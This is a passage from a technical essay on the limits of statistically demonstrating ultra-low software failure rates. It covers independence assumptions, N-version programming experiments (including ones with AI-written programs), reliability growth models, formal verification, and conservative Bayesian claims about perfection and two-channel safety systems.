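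The assumption of independence is easiest to defend for systems that return to the same state after each use, as reactor protection systems normally do after shutting down the reactor. Returning to the same state does not make the tests harder or the judge better, however, so it solves only part of the problem. Independence is still a common starting assumption in research. For example, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) treats software failures as independent trials.

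### Updates and changing surroundings

A program's chance of failure can change even if nobody alters the program. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that counts its own runs and produces a wrong answer when the counter overflows on run 65,536. After 65,535 successes, a tester would be very confident in the program, but the next run would be certain to fail. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing and then failed on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies running over the same period would have accumulated 35 million hours without a failure, and all of them would have failed on that same day.

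Daniels and Tudor conclude that the usual statistical model is flawed for most software, although it may suit a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Of their two examples, the counter is easier to answer, because a tester can treat everything between start-up and shut-down as one run, with the counter starting from zero each time. The results then apply only to runs of similar length. Restarting does not help with the calendar, which all the copies share.

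Most software also receives updates, and strictly speaking each one starts the record again. An alternative is to argue that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Regulators already accept such arguments. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires changes to a railway to leave it at least as safe overall. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what conclusions such an argument can support.

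In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the new system's expected failure probability is still 11%, because it might fail on every demand if either belief is wrong. A short test greatly lowers this figure.

| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
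| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

This partly answers Littlewood and Strigini's objection that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. A disastrous repair will show up quickly, so after a moderate test the remaining risk is that the repair did subtle harm. But the worst case never falls below one in 1,000, the limit on the old system, because the assessor has no reason to believe the new system is better than that.

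A subtle fault is still serious when the target failure rate is very low. Suppose the old system's limit was one failure in a billion demands, and the assessor's other beliefs are the same. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is about 4 in 100,000. Reducing it to two in a billion takes about 44 million clean tests. That is far fewer than the three billion needed to establish the original limit, but few developers could run 44 million tests after every update. If the assessor had better grounds for trusting both the old system and the update, the number of tests needed would fall roughly in proportion to the remaining doubt.

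Littlewood and colleagues show that using an old system's estimated failure rate as the prior for a new system can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. If the old system was very bad, an improvement may have made the new one just good enough to pass the tests, but not good enough for use. In one of their examples, after 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is about three times what the old system's prior would give.

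The belief that updates do no harm also needs evidence. In mechanical engineering, a manufacturer can replace a weak part, test the new part separately and leave the improved machine in service long enough to build up a record. Littlewood and Strigini think this could sometimes lead to very high reliability, but they warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. They also note that repairs to some large software systems eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it, so the developer of such a system cannot assume that the next repair will help just because earlier ones did.

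### "Proven in use"

Companies often want to use software in a safety-critical system because it has run well for years elsewhere, and they call such software "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client with logs of about 100 million hours in which an operating system performed a particular function without failure. The client wants to use it where the permitted rate is one failure in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, 30 million hours without failure would be enough.

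Ladkin and Littlewood do not accept this. What an operating system does can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so they treat the whole session from start-up to shut-down as one run, including the timing of every input. The same session hardly ever occurs twice. The old record applies only if the new use has an identical distribution of inputs, and they cannot see how the client could show that it does. Even treating each session as a fresh run may be wrong. The Linux kernel, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so some data from the previous session remains.

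A literal demand for identical inputs would rule out almost any inference from experience, since no two years of use are identical. Bishop and Povyakalo's calculation suggests a less strict rule for known kinds of input that have all been tested many times, because changes in their frequencies then have a limited effect. But Ladkin and Littlewood have good reason to be strict, because some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The old logs will usually contain no examples of this. If the combination occurs once in 10,000 inputs in the new application, it adds one failure per 10,000 inputs, even if the two uses are otherwise the same.

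Dependence on the surroundings can be just as hard to find. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good signal would not have revealed the problem.

The client's logs must also include every failure, even those that another failure hid. This is hard to achieve for ordinary software, because users may restart it without reporting the failure. The best candidates for a "proven in use" claim are therefore functions with a clear task that return to a known state after each use, such as those that shut down a plant. Some programs that need a memory can also qualify if engineers can separate the memory from the safety function. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a temperature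 monitor. One part uses past readings to calculate how fast the temperature is rising, and another part responds only to the result. The statistics can then apply to the second part if the engineers also account for failures of the first.

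## Predicting a low failure rate from debugging trends or from several independent versions

A manufacturer that cannot run a program for billions of hours may still hope to infer its failure rate from something easier to measure. It could use the debugging record, since a program usually fails less often as programmers repair it. It could also take a vote among several separately written versions of the program. Each version would then need only a moderately low failure rate, which a test of practical length can demonstrate.

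### Extrapolating from repairs

Reliability growth models estimate a program's failure rate from its earlier failures, which a tester who counts only the hours since the last repair ignores. Programmers run the program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again, recording how long each version ran before failing. The tester fits a curve to these times and extends it to estimate the failure rate of the newest version, which may hardly have run at all.

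Littlewood and Strigini regard these models as the most mature technique for assessing software, and think they often give accurate predictions when the target is modest. No single model suits every program, but a tester can check which ones have predicted a given program's failures well so far.

Butler and Finelli tried to push the method down to ultra-low rates. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured how often successive versions of six programs failed. For a program called A1, Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability:

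ln pₙ = 0.2358 − 1.415n

Here pₙ is the probability that version n fails on one input. On this line, each repair divides the failure probability by about 4.1.

| Version of A1 | Measured failure probability per input | Value on the fitted line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

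Butler and Finelli's requirement is again one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. At ten inputs a second, that allows one bad input in about 360 trillion. The line drops below this level once the programmers have removed 23 faults. But they cannot repair the 23rd fault until it causes a failure, and at the predicted rate this would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

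The wait would be long for almost any program. Before the last repair, the program must still fail more often than the requirement allows, or it would not need the repair. A program just above the limit fails about once in 1.1 million years. The wait can be much shorter only if the last repair greatly reduces the failure rate, and on A1's line a repair reduces it only by a factor of about four.

Growth models save some time, since the rule of three would call for 3.4 million years. But the tester has to assume the line still holds more than eleven powers of ten below the lowest failure probability anyone measured. A1's data give little reason to assume this. From the third version on, each repair cut the failure probability by a factor of only about 1.5, and a line through those last four points would require 68 repairs instead of 23.

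Butler and Finelli also consider a slow system that receives one input a minute, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. If testing runs a thousand times faster than real time, A1's last fault would take 42 years to appear. A few hundred computers could now run that testing in a couple of months. But a failure-free test of the final version would take only about eight times as long and would not depend on a fitted line.

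Littlewood and Strigini use the testing of a real command and control system to show how the returns from debugging diminish. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure at various stages of testing.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

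Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the running time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, roughly as the square root of the running time. If this continued, making the program a thousand times more reliable would take about a million times as much testing.

This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing one reduces the failure rate less. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite Adams's 1984 study of problem reports on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults found each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a program's only faults were 100 of these, it would fail about once every 50 years, and repairing one would lengthen that interval by about six months.

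The tester also cannot be sure that the trend will continue. Littlewood and colleagues plot the failure rate of a system in use, which falls steeply and then levels off near one failure in 100 hours. They could not tell from the curve whether the rate would ever drop below half that. A new debugging team or a new function can also break the trend. Most reliability growth models assume that every repair works, or average over good and bad repairs, so their predictions can be too optimistic if the last repair was a bad one.

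### Three versions and a vote

Engineers have long used redundancy to protect machines against worn-out parts. If three computers do the same job and the system acts on their majority vote, it still works when one of them breaks. But three copies of one program all have the same faults, so in N-version programming, separate teams write N versions from the same specification, in the hope that the versions will have different faults.

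With three versions, the vote can fail only if at least two versions fail on the same input, which is a coincident failure. Let P₁₂ be the probability that versions 1 and 2 both fail on an input, and P₁₂₃ the probability that all three fail. Then

P(system fails) = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

The last term is needed because the other three each include the triple failures. If every version has the same failure probability p, and if they fail independently, each pair has a coincident failure probability of p² and the formula becomes

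P(system fails) = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, the voting system then seems to fail only three times in a trillion (3 × 10⁻¹²). By the rule of three, it takes about three million inputs to show that a version fails no more than once in a million, or five weeks at one input a second. At that speed, Butler and Finelli's formula gives the voting system a failure rate of about one in 93 million hours, so five weeks of testing would appear to show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 years.

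Independence is a very strong assumption. It means that when version 1 fails on an input, version 2 still has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing on the same input. Suppose that chance is really one in a thousand. When one version failed, the other would still almost always work, but P₁₂ would be 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻¹², so the system would fail about a thousand times as often as the formula predicts.

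Without independence, the tester has to measure P₁₂ directly. Butler and Finelli, adapting an argument by Miller, point out that the system's failure probability cannot be lower than P₁₂, because the vote fails whenever versions 1 and 2 both fail. To claim a system failure probability below one in a billion, the tester must therefore know that the probability of failing together is below one in a billion for every pair of versions. The formula doesn't multiply these probabilities by another small number, so measuring them takes about as long as testing the whole system as a single program.

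Even a century of testing can badly mislead. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Suppose coincident failures actually occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, over 300 times as often. Over a hundred years, the testers would have a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failure, but they would see about 26 failures of single versions, all safely outvoted. This record would look like excellent evidence that voting works. But from 26 outvoted failures, the testers could rule out only the possibility that more than about one in nine failures is coincident, and the true share in this example is well below that.

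Experiments can therefore show that fairly unreliable programs do not fail independently, but they cannot show that ultra-reliable ones do. Butler and Finelli considered whether researchers might instead find a general formula that predicts coincident failures from more easily measured quantities. To validate the formula, researchers would have to test many ultra-reliable systems for over 100,000 years each, which is far more work than testing the one system they wanted to know about.

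### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using programs that failed together often enough to observe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes their experiment, in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to judge from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and 15 of its intermediate results were yes-or-no conditions, mostly geometrical. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each was given a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs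 with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0007 per input. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas about 127 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). More than half of the 1,255 inputs made at least three programs fail, and two made eight fail. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, because the result was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction and the threshold was 2.33.

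About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made them give different answers in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of the inputs that the second did. Using programs from two universities did not help much, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both.

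Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They added that in their own experiment at UCLA, with six versions in six languages, they had found very few shared faults. Avizienis dismissed the student programmers' work as a "casual programming process".

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can also make programs fail together, and some that did so in their own experiment were in quite different parts of the programs. Their students' programs also had lower failure rates than any the UCLA group had published. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms,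 which Knight and Leveson thought left the programmers little room to differ.

Knight and Leveson's case is stronger than their critics'. A stricter process would probably have left fewer faults, but the critics offered no evidence that the remaining ones would cause independent failures. The UCLA figures, though small, suggest the opposite. Of the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance, two were an identical pair. Later tests found only five more faults, and two of these were again an identical pair. Mistakes that several programmers make may also be harder for testers to notice.

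Knight and Leveson also cite a NASA experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors, since otherwise there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it needs to. That is true of an aircraft that needs continuous control. Joseph's objection is stronger for the Swedish railway system that they describe, which turns its signals red whenever its two programs disagree. Disagreement there causes a delay, and the main danger is that both programs make the same mistake.

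Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the program they had studied. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. They advised waiting for more evidence before using it in crucial systems whose safety analysis relied on independence.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers can work in complete isolation and still write programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why. They imagine drawing programmers at random from a large population. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programmers whose programs would fail on it. One randomly chosen program then has a failure probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs. For two programs to fail together on a particular input, both programmers must have got it wrong, which has a probability of θ(x)².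 Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term alone would be the answer if the versions failed independently. The variance is zero only if practically every input is equally hard, with the same θ, which is hardly ever realistic.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that 10% of programmers get it wrong, and that nobody gets the other inputs wrong. A single program fails on one input in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 100 million. They actually fail together on one in 100,000, because a failure of the first program means the input is hard, and the second program then has a 10% chance of failing too.

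In one hypothetical population that Eckhardt and Lee analyze, a program fails on average on two in 10,000 inputs, and no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17.

Adding versions can make the system worse. If 60% of programmers would write a version that fails on a particular input, a majority vote is more likely to fail on that input with many versions than with few. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the programmers' versions would fail. If that share is one in a million, no number of versions from those programmers can reliably bring the failure probability below one in a million.

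Littlewood and Miller extended this model in 1989 to versions that teams produce by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two methods find the same inputs hard:

P(both fail) = (average of θ for method A) × (average of θ for method B) + covariance

The covariance can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. This makes forced differences in method worth trying. But relying on a negative covariance at the ultra-low level would require measuring it there, which again takes an impractical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini argue that low dependence between versions in past projects is not enough either, because it does not make success in the next project almost certain.

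Recent experiments with programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the Knight–Leveson specification to five AI coding tools running 23 different models. They obtained 48 acceptable programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form an obtuse triangle. Using different languages offered little protection. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

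In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests the programs failed. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence would predict. On extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, the figure was 72%, and the excess of shared failures was larger. This would be expected if hard inputs are a main cause of programs failing together.

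### What several versions do gain

Voting can still make a system much more reliable. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs had an average failure probability of 0.00004, about 18 times lower than that of a single program. Their published failure counts imply that the groups' failure probability would have been about 0.000001, or about 40 times lower still, if the programs had failed independently.

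Much of the benefit of using several versions comes from outvoting an unusually bad one. One of the 27 student programs caused more than half of all the failures. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, single programs failed on 387 inputs on average and groups of three on 131. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, and without it the average for single programs would have been 173. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance, since software projects vary widely in quality and nobody knows beforehand which version will turn out badly.

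The vote could not remove failures caused by shared misunderstandings. About 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, and the averages imply that nearly every group that failed at all failed on about that many. It seems that the vote usually either removed every failure or let through many shared ones.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the improvement from voting among several versions as a share of what it would be if the versions failed independently. The share was 43% with three versions and 44% with five. It was only about a quarter when all the versions came from one model.

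Even identical copies of a program can sometimes help, if they do not receive exactly the same inputs in the same order. Littlewood and colleagues report that Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software, survived 82% of software failures. Many of those failures occurred only in particular states of the operating system and its programs, and the two copies were rarely in the same state at once.

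Testers can also use several versions to check one another automatically in a long test. They run the versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, without having to work out the correct answers first. Knight and Leveson warn that such a test will miss any input on which all the versions give the same wrong answer. This makes it a poor way to demonstrate an ultra-low failure rate, though it is good for finding faults. A designer who doesn't want to assume that versions fail independently may do better to pair a complex program with one simple enough to prove correct.

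It is still unclear whether several versions are worth their cost. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a system that used several versions, but they found too little public data to say whether other methods would have achieved more for the same money. Airbus used different versions of the software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separate teams would have had to limit their contact with the system engineers, and that contact helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus's case for certifying its aircraft as airworthy did not rely on the different versions, which only added to confidence in it.

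## What proof, good practice and prior belief can add

A manufacturer that cannot test a program for billions of hours must base most of its confidence in a very low failure rate on what it knew before the tests. Manufacturers usually justify a strong prior belief by pointing to the care they took in developing the program, or by proving mathematically that it is correct. Both are better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has faults but almost never fails.

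### A record of good projects

Suppose a company has completed n projects using the same method, and every program met its reliability target. If the company starts by giving equal weight to every possible success rate for the method, then

P(the next program meets its target) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes in ten projects give a 92% chance that the next project will succeed. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row and reaching 99.9% takes 998, and few companies have completed that many comparable safety-critical programs.

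The company also cannot tell whether its past programs met a very strict target, because even 10 million hours without a failure would be far too few to show it.

The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones. The US National Research Council, in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), doubts that this holds for software. A factory can judge its production line by sampling identical parts, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice. The Council accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but considers the correlation too weak to be evidence of dependability. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, goes further and writes that nobody has ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a process model and product quality.

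Counts of defects in finished programs are more informative. Ladkin and three other specialists agreed that good practice at the time left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of code. The best results Ladkin knew of came from the company Praxis High Integrity Systems. Per 1,000 lines, it measured 0.22 defects in a system that advises on helicopter landings on ships and 0.04 in a smart card project.

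These figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that a program has no defects. If defects occur independently, at an average of d per 1,000 lines, a program of L thousand lines has none with probability exp(−dL).

| Length of program | 1 defect per 1,000 lines | 0.22 per 1,000 lines | 0.04 per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 lines | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| 1,000 lines | 37% | 80% | 96% |
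| 10,000 lines | 0.005% | 11% | 67% |
| 100,000 lines | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2% |

The true chances are probably lower, since the counts include only known defects. But many defects are harmless. The estimate suggests that good practice can justify a strong belief that a program is perfect if it has a few hundred lines, but not if it is large.

### Covering every input

A tester can try every input to a very small program, and so may need no prior. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it could take less than four hours to test all 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. The operational profile then no longer matters, provided the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs. But each further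 8-bit number multiplies the time by 256, so a fourth would increase it to 39 days and a fifth to 27 years.

A mathematical proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. The engineer writes a model of how the computer carries out each instruction, and a specification, which states in mathematical terms what the program must or must not do. The engineer then proves that the program, running on that model, satisfies the specification for every input. A separate program, the proof checker, can verify each step.

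Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had small programs that test these libraries by feeding them random inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these programs would exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs that are just 20 bytes long, so no amount of testing could have established the same result.

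The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. They do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never call. They also do not show that the libraries give correct answers, so an image decoder that turned every picture upside down could still have a valid proof that it never crashes. Claude repaired bugs while working on the proofs, so some of them apply only to the repaired code, and it could not find proofs for some programs.

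### Two ways a proof can mislead

A proof may contain a mistake, or it may be a correct proof about a model that differs from the real world. Automatic checking greatly reduces the first risk. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for one project. Nobody could have read all of that code, but nobody needed to, because the core of the Rocq proof checker verified it. A mistake in the proof could get through only if the checker was faulty.

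The second risk is harder to reduce. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes running random inputs through a version of the zlib compression library that had been proved correct in the language Lean. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that runs Lean programs. The proof covered only the library and assumed that the runtime was correct.

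People can also misunderstand what a proof covers. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), by Symbolic Software, reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which specialises in formal verification. In Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan stresses that developers must explain exactly what they have verified, against which specification and on which assumptions. Cryspen started revising its documentation that week to make this clearer. The word "verified" alone gives a buyer little idea of what could still go wrong. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus think that specifications and models have become the main bottleneck now that AI can write much of the proof.

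To turn a proof into a prior, an assessor needs to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collected this information. The many new proofs should make this easier. If people used and attacked all 239 of Claude's programs for years without finding a violation, the rule of three would put the share of such proofs that fail in practice below about 1.3%. That bound would be useful, but it would still leave an assessor far less than 99.9% sure of the next proof.

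### Stating only what one can defend

The assessors of the Sizewell B protection system sometimes reasoned roughly that, since they were fairly confident it would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, they could claim the more cautious figure of one in 1,000 and treat it as true. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask whether such reasoning is ever justified in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

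Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, does not require a complete prior. The assessor makes only the statements that he or she can defend, and the calculation then uses the worst prior that is consistent with them. Suppose an assessor believes with confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is no higher than y, and will not say more. In the worst case, the favourable part of the belief sits exactly at y, and the remaining part, x, sits at certain failure. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is then

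P(failure) = x + y − xy

An assessor who is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is no higher than one in 10,000 must therefore assume a worst-case probability of about 1%, almost all of it from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. To support a worst-case figure of one in 1,000, the assessor would need to be 99.91% sure of the one in 10,000 claim. The Sizewell argument therefore works only for someone who is already nearly certain of that stronger claim.

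Even a short test helps a lot, because a system that always fails cannot pass it. After the system passes some tests, the worst case is a failure rate low enough for it to have passed them but still high enough to do harm. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000, or 0.0005. Before any tests, the worst-case failure probability is 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.00057.

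The figure cannot drop below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, because the assessor has said nothing about lower failure rates. To claim a lower figure, the assessor would have to say how likely the failure rate is to be below, for instance, one in a million. Bishop and colleagues point out that experts are very bad at judging such extreme probabilities.

### The probability of perfection

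They think experts would be more comfortable saying that a program may have no faults. If a program has a simple task, a simple design and a formal proof, an engineer might reason that the developers may well have got everything right. That seems easier to judge than whether a program too complex to be perfect fails less than once in a billion hours.

*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) defines a perfect program as one that will never fail in a particular operating environment, however long it runs. A program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and answers yes or no could plausibly be perfect, because it may need only a few lines of code.

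Let θ be the assessor's belief, before the tests, that the system is perfect. The assessor says nothing about how often it fails if it is not. After n clean demands, the formula from Bishop and colleagues gives

P(failure on the next demand) ≤ (1 − θ) z (1 − z)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)ⁿ]

where z is whichever failure probability makes the right-hand side largest.

Suppose θ is 90% and the system passes 10,000 demands. The worst value of z is about one in 9,600. A system that bad has a 35% chance of passing the test, so the 10% doubt shrinks to about 3.8%. Multiplying this by one in 9,600 gives about 4 in a million. The equal-weight prior gives one in 10,000 after the same test, about 25 times as high.

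| Belief in perfection before the test | Worst-case failure probability after 10,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed to reach one in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 278 million |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 million |
| 99.9% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 370,000 |

Proof and testing work well together because, once the doubt that a system is perfect is small, cutting that doubt by a factor of ten helps as much as running ten times as many tests. An assessor who used the equal-weight prior, with no added belief in perfection, would need a billion demands without a failure to reach a failure probability of one in a billion per demand.

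The table assumes that the tests could reveal any fault. As with doubts about the harness and the judge, even a small chance of a fault that the tests cannot reveal raises the expected failure probability, and more tests of the same kind would not remove that increase.

Being confident that a system is perfect is especially useful when the system has a long life. Zhao considers an emergency system that must be 99% likely to handle every demand in its lifetime. Its probability of failure on each demand can be no more than one in 10,000 if it will face 100 demands, and one in a million if it will face 10,000. But someone who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be at least 99% sure that it will never fail, however many demands it faces.

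The aviation requirement of one failure in a billion hours sounds much less demanding when it is expressed as 90% confidence that a system is perfect. If a manufacturer is 90% sure that a critical system is perfect, the chance that it will ever fail anywhere in the fleet is at most 10%. A system that fails once in a billion hours on average has about the same chance of failing at least once in the 100 million hours that a large fleet flies.

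The two systems carry different risks, however. The one with the known failure rate has only about a 0.5% chance of failing twice or more in the life of the fleet. If the possibly perfect system has a fault, nobody knows how often it will fail, and several aircraft could crash before anyone finds the cause. The manufacturer would therefore still need to test that system enough to rule out frequent failures.

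Clean tests can do little to confirm that a program is perfect. Zhao notes that it is practically impossible to tell a perfect program from one with an extremely low failure rate by watching them run. In the worst case, an assessor who starts 90% sure of perfection is still only 90% sure after a billion clean demands. By then, though, any remaining faults must be so rare that they hardly matter for the next demand.

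### Pairing a complex program with a simple one

Most useful programs are too large for anyone to believe they are perfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, therefore consider a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A does the normal work and is as complex as it needs to be. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, and its only job is to bring the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously.

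Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary versions of a program is not valid, because the versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs. But whether B has a fault does not depend on the input, so A failing on a hard input does not make B any more likely to be imperfect. The formula is also cautious, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

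In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor may have reasons to doubt both channels at once. For example, the people who wrote the requirements may have misunderstood the danger, so that both channels do the wrong thing. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how to allow for this. Let C be the probability of such a common cause, and let P_A and P_B be the assessor's estimates for the two channels otherwise. Then

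P(system fails on a demand) = C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

The chapter sets P_A and P_B at one in 1,000 each, a figure that testing can support for A and careful analysis can support for B. It sets C at one in 100,000, which it says is the lowest figure Britain's nuclear industry may claim for common-cause faults. The result is about 1.1 in 100,000.

More than 90% of this comes from C. Making both channels ten times better would reduce the total only from 1.1 to 1.001 in 100,000. While C remains at one in 100,000, no improvement to the two channels could bring the system near one failure in a billion demands. Any further effort should therefore go into checking the requirements and whatever else the channels share.

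Sizewell B has a similar arrangement, with a software-based primary system and a simpler hardware system that can also shut the reactor down. The software's target could be relaxed partly because a stronger claim was possible for the hardware. Littlewood and Strigini give one in 10 million as the requirement for the whole protection system, which is one in 1,000 for the software multiplied by one in 10,000 for the hardware. The actual safety case was more detailed, since the two systems do not protect against exactly the same emergencies. The multiplication would also need an argument that the systems rarely fail together. Littlewood and Rushby's formula provides one only if the figure for the hardware is the probability that it has any fault at all.

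A design like this doesn't require any one part to be ultra-reliable, but it needs a safe state that a simple channel can reach. A reactor can shut down and a train can stop. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its simple channel would have to be able to fly it. Ashmore also notes that the safety argument must consider what happens if a monitor triggers the safe state unnecessarily. An unnecessary reactor shutdown mainly costs money, but an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

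### What regulators accept

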